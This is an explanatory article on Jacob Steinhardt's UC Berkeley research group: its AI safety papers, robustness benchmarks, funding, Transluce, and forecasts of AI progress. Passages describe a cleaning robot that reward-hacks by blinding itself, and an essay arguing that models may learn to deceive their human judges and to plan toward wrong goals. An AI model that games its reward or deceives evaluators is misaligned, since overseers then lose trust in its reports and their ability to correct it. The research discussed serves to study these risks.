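# Jacob Steinhardt's research group at UC Berkeley: robustness, forecasting and understanding language models

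## Who are Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley, and where did the group come from?

Jacob Steinhardt leads a machine-learning research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns its behavior from data instead of following programmed rules. The group studies how such systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, how quickly their abilities grow, and what happens inside them. Steinhardt is an associate professor in Statistics and in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a biography for a conference on AI in Singapore. He is also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

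The group is probably best known for its benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. One of them, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The group's newer work leans toward interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it deals with activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. In an AI2050 *Community Perspective* interview, Steinhardt gave an example of why activations matter. When he asked a language model about himself, it replied that it knew nothing about him, but its internal representation of UC Berkeley, where he works, was active. His explanation was that training meant to prevent false statements had also suppressed true ones.

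### From graph theory to robustness

Steinhardt began his undergraduate degree at MIT expecting to become a mathematics professor and work on graph theory. In a podcast interview from around 2021, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, he recalls enjoying a summer of combinatorics research but wondering what impact it had. He tried economics, biology, cognitive science and robotics. The last two seemed to him to lack foundations that machine learning could supply. In 2011 he also believed that AI would change the world within 50 or 100 years. He had read that it could be very dangerous and that it could be among the best technologies ever made. He wasn't sure what to think, but he considered the question important.

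Steinhardt did his doctorate at Stanford under the computer scientist Percy Liang, where he first studied how to reason well with limited computing power. Translation programs of that period had to search through a vast number of possible output sentences, and he worked on doing such searches with less computation. Deep learning then removed most of the problem, because a neural network can build the sentence one word at a time, and he now calls the topic poorly timed.

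Next he tried to find ways to state formally what a program is supposed to do. That proved too hard, so he turned to the more modest question of what makes ordinary software dependable. Part of his answer was that users know when it should work and when it shouldn't. Machine learning offers only a weak guarantee of this kind, which is that a system should perform well if the data it is used on follow the same distribution as the data it learned from. Steinhardt thought this was a bad contract because the condition is very strict and nobody can check it by looking at one input, since a distribution is a property of the whole dataset. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift.

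Another reason Steinhardt worried about unfamiliar situations was that an AI system's mistakes about human values may be harder to correct than its mistakes about the world. A system keeps receiving observations that can correct its wrong beliefs about the world, but it depends on people to correct its wrong ideas about what they want. They may be unable to do so often enough, especially if the system acts faster than they can follow or is smarter than they are. This was his answer to the argument that machines can learn complicated human wishes because they learn about a complicated world well enough.

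In his last two years at Stanford, Steinhardt began studying deliberate attacks on models. Some of this work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. The rest dealt with corrupted training data, such as records an attacker might plant by opening fake user accounts. His Stanford page lists his thesis as *Robust Learning: Information Theory and Algorithms*. He says most of what got him an academic job came from those two years.

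Before taking that job he spent a year away from universities: four months at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, two months on vacation, and six months at the AI company OpenAI. A team at OpenAI had designed tools for drawing pictures of what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to, and Steinhardt tried them on models they weren't designed for. The pictures had little recognizable meaning when the networks were trained on a small set of images, but much more when they were trained on the full set. The experience convinced him that large experiments can reveal things that small ones don't, and he wanted to run large ones when he joined the Berkeley faculty in the fall of 2019.

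### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

By then Steinhardt was already known in the small field of AI safety for a paper from June 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had one aim in mind and the finished system did something harmful and unexpected. Steinhardt, the third of its six authors, was still a Stanford student. Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley.

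Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers can't measure everything they mean by a clean office, so they reward the robot for something measurable, such as seeing no mess. A score that stands in for what the designers want is called a proxy reward. The robot can raise this score by cleaning, but also by disabling its own vision or covering the mess with something it can't see through. Raising the proxy reward in ways that defeat the designers' aim is called reward hacking. A different problem arises if the robot learns to clean offices properly and is then moved to a factory. Habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous there, and the robot might not recognize the difference. This problem is called distribution shift, and it can occur even when the reward has no flaw.

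The office robot also illustrates the other three problems. It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (negative side effects). It should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). While experimenting with ways to mop, it should never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration).

These problems are harder than they look. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A more general remedy is to penalize all change by subtracting *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But this gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including those that people make. The designer might instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing,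 which leaves only the changes the robot caused. But "doing nothing" is unclear, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly being passive. Amodei and his co-authors offered several such proposals, along with objections to them, and called the proposals preliminary.

The choice of a cleaning robot also reflected Amodei and colleagues' view that researchers could study the difficulties behind AI accidents in existing systems. Public debate had focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and they thought such scenarios invited imprecise speculation. They expected the same difficulties to grow as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complex surroundings. One limit of their scheme is that it sorts accidents by the stage of technical design at which something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three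 of the problems to real cases to examine aspects that this kind of framework does not adequately cover.

### The 2019 research overview

Steinhardt's own "AI Alignment Research Overview" is broader. It appeared as an online document in 2019, more than three years after *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt defined an aligned system as one whose actions move the world toward states that humans want. He acknowledged that humans want different things, but mostly set that difficulty aside.

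The overview begins from a textbook model of a rational agent. The agent has beliefs *P* about the world and a value function *U*, and it picks the action *a* with the highest expected value, E*ₚ*[*U* | *a*]. It can therefore go wrong in its beliefs or in its values, and Steinhardt derived four research problems from this:

- Scalable reward generation means producing accurate information about what people want, even in situations that people find hard to judge.
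- Reward learning means allowing for the errors that remain in that information. A proxy reward and the real aim usually rise together for a while, and past some point more of the one brings less of the other.
- Out-of-distribution robustness concerns the beliefs: the system should cope with distribution shift, or at least notice that it is on unfamiliar ground.
- Acting conservatively means choosing safe actions in light of all the uncertainty that is left.

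Steinhardt thus brought reward hacking and distribution shift into a single framework. He then added kinds of work that *Concrete Problems* had not treated as separate topics. One was detecting failures in advance, by looking inside models or deliberately attacking them to find weak points. He also wanted more practical experience of which methods work, and a way to combine many components safely, in case powerful AI turned out to need a hundred engineers and 300,000 lines of code.

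Steinhardt thought that machine-learning researchers undervalued thought experiments, such as asking what would happen if a system maximized its reward, but he was uncomfortable relying on them alone. He argued that concrete examples of a problem direct research better and persuade more people to care, as adversarial examples had done for image recognition. He warned that the overview did not describe his personal interests, though it overlapped heavily with them. Much of his group's later work fits under the overview's headings, especially robustness and the early detection of failures.

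### Students, co-authors and credit

Most of that work has many authors. Steinhardt's doctoral students at Berkeley have included Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns, Alexander Wei, Erik Jones, Ruiqi Zhong, Alexander Pan and Meena Jagadeesan. He advised several of them jointly with other professors. He has also worked with Jagadeesan on the theory of markets and recommender systems, which is more mathematical than the group's other work.

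In machine learning, the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who led the work, and the last to a senior researcher who supervised it. ML Anthology's 80-entry bibliography, *Steinhardt, Jacob*, lists Pan first on a 2026 paper about translating activations into ordinary language, and Jones first on a 2025 paper about misusing several safe models in combination. Steinhardt is last on both. Some coauthors are outside collaborators. Neel Nanda, for example, led a study with Steinhardt of how a small network learns arithmetic, but was not his student.

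*Concrete Problems* has six authors, including Steinhardt, and marks Amodei and Olah as its equal main contributors. Hendrycks led the work on MMLU. Transluce obscures this division of labor in a fundraising appeal on the donation site Manifund, which credits Steinhardt with having written *Concrete Problems* and designed MMLU.

### Who pays for the Berkeley lab

The first large grant came within months of Steinhardt's arrival. In December 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 over three years so that he could pay students to work on robustness, value learning and related topics, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000 for the lab's running costs.

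The later grants paid for computing power. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,443,540 over three years to Hofvarpnir Studios, not the university, to build and maintain a computing cluster for Steinhardt's lab (Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*). Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence were to use the cluster too. A further $2,587,634 over three years followed in May 2025, this time to Berkeley, so that the lab could buy computing power itself (Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*). The four grants total about $5.24 million, roughly 77% of it for computing, which fits the lesson Steinhardt drew from his months at OpenAI.

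Steinhardt had consulted part-time for Open Philanthropy, the funder of these grants, as a student and then worked there. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. On November 18, 2025, the organization announced that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Steinhardt also won a 2023 Early Career Fellowship from AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. His project, according to AI2050's page *Jacob Steinhardt*, is to build AI systems that discover and explain important facts about other AI systems, with ways to verify the explanations without trusting the AI that produced them. In 2024 he helped start an organization with much the same aim.

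### Transluce

Steinhardt launched Transluce in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, who became its chief scientist. Schwettmann came from MIT, where she earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences and then studied the internal representations of neural networks, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*. Steinhardt has kept his professorship at Berkeley.

In their founding letter for Transluce, he and Schwettmann argued that companies cannot be the main judges of their own systems' safety, because commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. They therefore wanted outsiders to have open tools for inspecting AI models, so that anyone could test whether the tools work. They were also concerned about scale, because a model's activations are megabytes of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, and its training data are about as large as the internet. They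 concluded that AI would have to do much of the work of reading this data.

That is a reason not to leave the work to companies. The letter contains no similar argument against universities, but Transluce's budget suggests one, since few professors can hire on the scale it planned. In its Manifund appeal, Transluce aimed to raise $11 million for a single year, more than twice the total of the four grants to the Berkeley lab. It planned to spend 60% of the money on expanding its research, with new engineers, a dedicated infrastructure team and ten times the computing budget.

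Most of Transluce's money comes from donations; about 20% is earned revenue, according to the appeal. Some of the donors work for companies whose models Transluce examines. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic, 6% from employees of OpenAI, and nothing from AI developers as organizations. The employees' donations were unrestricted personal gifts, which give the companies less influence than a contract would. But 38% is still a lot for a lab that exists because other people have conflicts of interest. The policy rules out funding that gives a donor editorial control, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

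Transluce's first arrangement inside a company will put some strain on that independence. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which Transluce published on November 13, 2026, describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI will cover the computing costs but pay no fee. It also approves the staff members, decides on requests for further access, and may ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce otherwise keeps editorial control, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is due to receive the full report.

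## How did the group test the reliability and abilities of AI systems?

Steinhardt's Stanford work on corrupted data belongs to robust statistics, the study of how to draw sound conclusions from partly wrong data. After he moved to Berkeley, his students began testing trained AI systems, first on unusual photographs and then on school and professional exams.

### Averages that survive corrupted data

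Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) described the problem as a game in *Resilience*. Alice receives a set of genuine data points, adds some false ones wherever she likes, and hands the mixture to Bob. She knows the method he will use to estimate the average of the genuine points. If the genuine points lie close together, Bob can discard any that are far away. This works poorly when each point consists of many numbers, because even genuine points then tend to be far apart. Alice can place her points about as far from the average as the genuine points are, all on the same side, and shift the average.

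Bob can do better if the genuine data are resilient, meaning that their average barely moves when someone removes any small fraction of the points. Formally, a set *S* is (*σ*, *ε*)-resilient around a point *μ* if every subset *T* with at least (1 − *ε*)|*S*| points satisfies

‖mean(*T*) − *μ*‖ ≤ *σ*.

Bob searches the mixture for any large resilient set and reports its center. The set he finds doesn't have to be the genuine one. Suppose there are 100 points, 10 of them false, and Bob finds a resilient set of 90. At most 10 of his points are false, so his set shares at least 80 points with the genuine set. The average of those shared points is within *σ* of the genuine center, because the genuine set is resilient, and within *σ* of Bob's center, because his set is resilient too. The two centers are therefore at most 2*σ* apart.

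In a one-dimensional example, the genuine points are 45 readings of 9 and 45 readings of 11, with an average of 10. Removing ten 11s lowers the average to 9.875, and removing ten 9s raises it to 10.125. No other removal of up to ten points moves it further, so *σ* is 0.125. If Alice adds ten readings of 1,000, the average of all 100 points rises to 109. Bob will reject any set containing even one of those readings because it isn't resilient, since removing that reading lowers the set's average by roughly 10.

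Alice does more damage to Bob's estimate by adding ten readings of 11. Bob might then choose all 55 of the 11s and 35 of the 9s. This set is exactly as resilient as the genuine one, but its center is 10.25. Bob's error is then 0.25, or 2*σ*, which is the most the proof allows.

The difficulty is the search. There are about 17 trillion ways to leave ten points out of 100, and the number explodes for larger sets. Steinhardt and colleagues also gave a fast method for data with limited variance in every direction. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) made such ideas practical for training models: their algorithm trains a model as usual, removes examples that pull its parameters unusually hard in a common direction, and trains again. With 1% of a spam filter's training data corrupted, the filter misclassified 7.4% of test emails, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defenses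 they tried. (Steinhardt was one of six authors, listed alphabetically.)

### Photographs that a model got wrong

*Sever* protects a model from bad training data, but not from distribution shift. Dan Hendrycks led the group's tests of this problem, mostly with image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture.

Researchers usually tested classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Some people called the best classifiers superhuman because of their scores, even though ImageNet photographs tend to be clear close-ups and a classifier can sometimes get the right answer from the background, for example by predicting "cow" when it detects green pasture. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested how classifiers perform without these easy photographs.

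ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 categories. To build it, the researchers downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They deleted every picture that either version got right, and any where either version gave the correct answer more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear pictures by hand.

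DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, classified about 2% of them correctly, about 90 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Graduate students got about 90% right. Classifiers labeled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

An obvious objection is that a test built from a classifier's failures makes photographs seem harder to classify than they usually are. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so a score of 2% does not estimate how well classifiers identify dragonflies in general. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged keeping only the hardest images and ignoring those of intermediate difficulty. The selection probably also skews comparisons between classifiers, since networks built like ResNet-50 are more likely to share its mistakes.

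Selection doesn't explain everything, though, because networks of quite different designs did badly on the same photographs, while people had little trouble with them. ImageNet-A is good evidence that classifiers shared weaknesses that the standard test didn't reveal, but it doesn't show how often those weaknesses would matter in use. It was also useful for checking proposed remedies. Training on pictures with altered textures had worked well against artificial distortions but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Pretraining on about ten times as many labeled images raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 11.41%, and a network with a newer design reached 28.2%.

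### Different shifts, different remedies

Researchers disagreed about whether methods that helped with artificial distortions, such as simulated fog, would also help with natural changes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) suspected that the disagreement came from relying on too few tests, so they built four new ones for *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. A second set has 1,000 photographs with real blur. In the other two sets, one condition changes at a time. For the storefront set, the researchers trained classifiers on street photographs from North America and then varied the year, camera or country. For the clothing set, they varied the garment's size, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the garment was hidden.

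They compared four kinds of remedy: larger models, self-attention (network components that relate distant parts of an image), training on varied distorted copies of images, and pretraining on more data. The table gives their simplified summary, with the older test of artificial distortions for comparison.

| Remedy | Artificial distortions | Real blur | Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
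| Larger models | Helped | Helped | Helped | Little or no help |
| Self-attention | Helped | Helped | Little or no help | Little or no help |
| Varied distorted copies | Helped | Helped | Helped | Little or no help |
| Pretraining on more data | Helped | Helped | Little or no help | Little or no help |

No method helped on every kind of shift. On ImageNet-R, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the images, compared with 7.9% of ordinary photographs in the same categories. Training on two kinds of distorted copies of images reduced the ImageNet-R error rate to 53.2%. For storefronts, a change of year or camera barely affected the error rate. In France, the error rate was about 57% without the same training and 55% at best with it.

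This is probably because training on distorted copies teaches a network to rely less on texture. That helps when a photograph becomes an embroidery, but French shops differ from American ones in their architecture. A developer can therefore infer little about how a system will handle one kind of shift from its success against another. Attackers can also change their methods. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used a set of varied attacks called ImageNet-UA to show that existing defenses gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

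### Exams for language models

Meanwhile, existing tests had become too easy for language models. Models beat human scores on one popular set of language tasks within a year of its release, and roughly matched human scores on its harder successor a year after its release. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU in response, a test covering subjects that people have to study.

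Students collected the 15,908 questions in the MMLU benchmark from free online sources, including practice questions for graduate-school and medical licensing exams. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign and is hurt by explosives buried in the driveway, and the test-taker must decide whether the salesman can recover damages. Every question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% of them right.

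The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 43.9%, while the smaller versions did about as well as guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that other researchers had trained specifically to answer questions, scored 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and his co-authors roughly estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the scores of the top 5% of real exam-takers where they could find them and educated guesses elsewhere. It would take many different specialists to reach that score.

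GPT-3 also scored unevenly, with 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry. It could recite the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

MATH, from the following year, goes deeper into one subject. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, each with a worked solution. There are no options to choose from. The model has to produce a final answer, such as a number or a formula, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one. An easier problem gives Tom a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and asks how many different pairs he can choose. (The answer is seven.)

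The first models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. For comparison, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics scored 40%. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, missing the rest because of arithmetic errors.

The researchers concluded that making models bigger would not be enough and called for new algorithms. If the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable numbers) to reach even 40% accuracy, and GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They also found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. This no longer holds for the strongest models at mathematics, which are trained to reason at length before they answer.

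Two other tests from the group cover programming and moral judgment. APPS has 10,000 programming problems from websites where people practice coding. It grades solutions by running them on test cases, with an average of 21 for each problem in the half used for testing (*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, 2021). ETHICS checks whether a model can predict how most people would judge short everyday scenarios that draw on ideas such as justice, duty and well-being. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) called models' ability at the time "promising but incomplete."

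### How the tests have aged

By 2025 the best systems scored so high on both MMLU and MATH that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Researchers have moved to harder problems. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, and in April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of its benchmark problems and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 69.3%. Those problems are much harder than most of MATH, on which the best score in 2021 was 7%.

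*Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, a 2025 survey, lists a best overall score of about 70% on APPS, from a method built on GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Another GPT-4 method in the survey solved 71.1% of the introductory problems but only 23.3% of the competition problems. These results probably understate what current models can do.

Some of MMLU's answers are also wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers checked a subset of the questions by hand, tracing them to their original sources where possible. They found a "nonnegligible" proportion of errors, and their attempts to correct the test automatically did not go well. These errors hardly mattered when GPT-3 scored 44%, but they matter a lot for models that score near the top. If 5% of the answers were wrong, for example, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 95%, and another model could score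 higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

### Do benchmarks make AI safer?

MMLU, MATH and APPS measure ability, and one criticism of such work is that it speeds up the progress that worries safety researchers. A benchmark gives developers a target and a way to compare themselves with rivals. MATH also came with a large set of practice material, and pretraining on it let a small model match one 130 times its size. This work may have helped companies, but it is hard to know how much, since they had commercial reasons to want models that could calculate and write code.

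The case for measuring anyway appears in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), with Steinhardt as the last of four authors. They divided the field into four areas:

- Robustness means withstanding attacks and rare events.
- Monitoring means detecting misuse, malfunctions and hidden abilities.
- Alignment means giving systems goals that reflect human values, and pursuing those goals safely.
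- Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" treats measuring a model's abilities as part of monitoring, and argues that developers can make a model safer if they know what it can do, which they often don't. GPT-3, for example, learned some arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. The paper therefore calls for large research groups to scan models for dangerous abilities with a growing set of tests.

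They also wanted tests that push systems until they fail. Even stop signs can be hard to handle, since a self-driving car should disregard one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Such cases are rare, so average accuracy will hardly reflect them. They thought it unwise to wait for accidents, citing an estimate that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development.

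This is a good argument for measuring, but a particular safety test may still not measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether such tests do in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. The idea for the study came from Hendrycks, who was by then at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

They gave each of several dozen language models a single score for general ability. This score was the weighted combination of the models' results on a dozen benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, that varied most from model to model (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on each safety test. For image classifiers, they measured ability by accuracy on ImageNet.

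About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability, including two of the group's own, ETHICS (82.2%) and ImageNet-A (97.9%). For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. However, more capable chat models tended to be somewhat less resistant to attempts to talk them into breaking their rules.

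Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS tests knowledge of moral norms, which improves as models learn more about everything. A model may not act on that knowledge. They thought ImageNet-A might have measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer did. The original failures are real even if the correlation is high, because two tests can rank models in the same order when every model does far worse on one of them. But a high correlation suggests that ordinary progress will fix much of the problem without help from safety researchers.

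*Unsolved Problems*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, had already defined the field to focus on cases where greater ability could be expected to reduce safety, or where the problem would otherwise get harder within the decade. On the 2024 figures, resistance to manipulation still fits that description, but ETHICS and ImageNet-A do not. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report its correlation with general ability.

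## Can AI progress be forecast, and can AI systems forecast world events?

People can bet on benchmark scores because anyone can check them. In August 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9%, Steinhardt's group set up a contest to predict progress on four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best score that would be reported on each benchmark by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years.

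### The 2021 contest

Two of the benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exams in 57 subjects), were the group's own. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognize what happens in a video. The fourth question was how often a classifier would still correctly label small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset after an adversarial attack. The first results came in on June 30, 2022.

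| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Entrants gave a probability for every possible range of scores, but the table shows only their central estimates. A ten-point error in a central estimate matters less if the forecaster had said an error of that size was likely. But the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer. If the four questions were unrelated, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more such intervals only about 5% of the time. However, a better language model raises both scores, so the two misses were closer to one large surprise than to two separate ones.

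The timing made the surprise look larger. Google announced its Minerva model's 50.3% result on the last day that counted for the 2022 question. If Google had announced it a day later, the record for that question would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Timing doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts for later years. In 2021 the entrants expected 21% on MATH by June 2023, and the actual figure was 69.6%.

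Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty an entrant could express, which may explain the miss on MMLU. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the limit had kept the MMLU result out of his 90% interval. On MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast using software without the limit. They predicted MATH scores for 2026 and gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%. Low pay is a better explanation for the errors of the Hypermind entrants, who earned about $20 per question on average, but it doesn't apply to Samotsvety.

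Steinhardt's own expectations had been less accurate than the entrants' forecasts. He at first found their forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The robustness score was the only one to fall short of its forecast, which worried him because it suggested to him that abilities were advancing faster than safety, though one benchmark over one year is weak evidence for that.

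### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

In July 2022, after an hour's exercise with his research group, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, the group extended the past trend but assumed that progress would slow to about 60% of its earlier pace, which gave 71%. They also estimated that easy improvements to Minerva, such as training it on more mathematics or choosing better among its many attempts at a problem, would add about 21 points, which again gave 71%. They then allowed for a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. Steinhardt settled on a median of 73% after adjusting upward toward the forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events.

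The result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution. On MMLU his median was 82%, and GPT-4's score of 86.4% was at the 66th percentile. The MMLU result was again far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt rated his own forecasts about equal to those on Metaculus and better than Hypermind's, but noted that he had only two results to go on. He had also overlooked that larger models would be trained on more data, which was one source of progress.

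He compared these forecasts with a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts) predicted scores for 2024. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% on MATH. They did not know that Minerva had already scored 50.3%. The AI experts did better, although some of them may have done so because they had heard about Minerva in time.

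A 2021 forecast put the best MATH score in 2025 at 52%, but models passed that level two years early. By 2025, the best reported score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, was above 97%. Scores on MATH-500 and the full test are not directly comparable, but this result leaves little doubt that the forecast was far too low.

### Abilities that nobody has seen yet

Forecasts like these concern how fast a known score will rise. In a January 2022 essay, "More Is Different for AI," Steinhardt argued that larger systems would also behave in new ways. He took the title from the physicist Philip Anderson and gave the example of uranium, which does nothing special in small amounts but starts a nuclear chain reaction when enough of it is packed together. In AI, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do this. Steinhardt concluded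 that engineers should take thought experiments about future systems more seriously. But he also believed that people who rely on thought experiments tend to underestimate how much they can learn about future systems from experiments on existing ones.

His February 2023 essay "Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization" proposed two principles for predicting new abilities:

- If an ability would help a model do better on its training objective, it will probably appear eventually, even if there is little sign of it now.
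- As models grow and learn from more and better data, complex strategies tend to replace simple ones.

He applied these principles to two abilities that worried him. A model trained to please human judges might learn to fool them, because that can earn at least as much reward as doing the task well. It might also learn to choose its actions for their long-term consequences, since planning often improves performance. A planner with the wrong goal could do much more damage than a system that follows simple habits. The argument is a reason to look for such behavior before it is common. But it doesn't predict when the behavior will appear, and it's often hard to know in advance what would help a model in training, so the principles are harder to test than a forecast about MATH.

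"What will GPT-2030 look like?", from June 2023, is more specific. Steinhardt predicted that by 2030 a leading language model would be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking. He estimated that its developer would have enough computing power for copies of the model to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 0.4 million to 10 million years. Since the copies would be identical, they could share what they learned, and he thought they might gain the equivalent of 2,500 years of human learning in a day.

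The prediction about mathematics already looks good. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted in August that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. A year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and their success in mathematics was one reason he changed his mind. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. The estimates about copies depend on computing budgets and on how quickly models can share what they learn, so the success in mathematics does little to confirm them.

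### Autocast

When Steinhardt reviewed the first year of the Hypermind contest, he wondered whether AI systems could improve at forecasting as quickly as they had at mathematics. His group had just released Autocast, a benchmark for measuring this. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built it from 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. Some questions are true or false, some are multiple-choice, and others ask for a number or a date. One asked how many vacancies would arise on the US Supreme Court in 2021, and another asked what Vladimir Putin's approval rating would be three months after a potential invasion of Ukraine.

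About half of the questions were still open, so the researchers used only resolved ones for the test. They trained models on questions from before mid-2021 and tested them on questions that resolved in the following year. They also supplied more than 200 gigabytes of news articles, sorted by publication date, so that a model could read only what a human forecaster might have read at the time.

The best model got 65.4% of the true-or-false questions right, compared with 50% for guessing and 92.4% for the combined forecast of the human participants. The gap was wider on multiple-choice questions, where the best model got 36.9% and the humans got 81.0%. One model's score on true-or-false questions rose from 60.0% to 65.4% when it could read ten relevant news articles.

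### How the 2024 system worked

Accuracy is a crude way to judge forecasts, because it treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% forecast. The usual alternative is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

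Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 100% can expect a worse score of 0.30.

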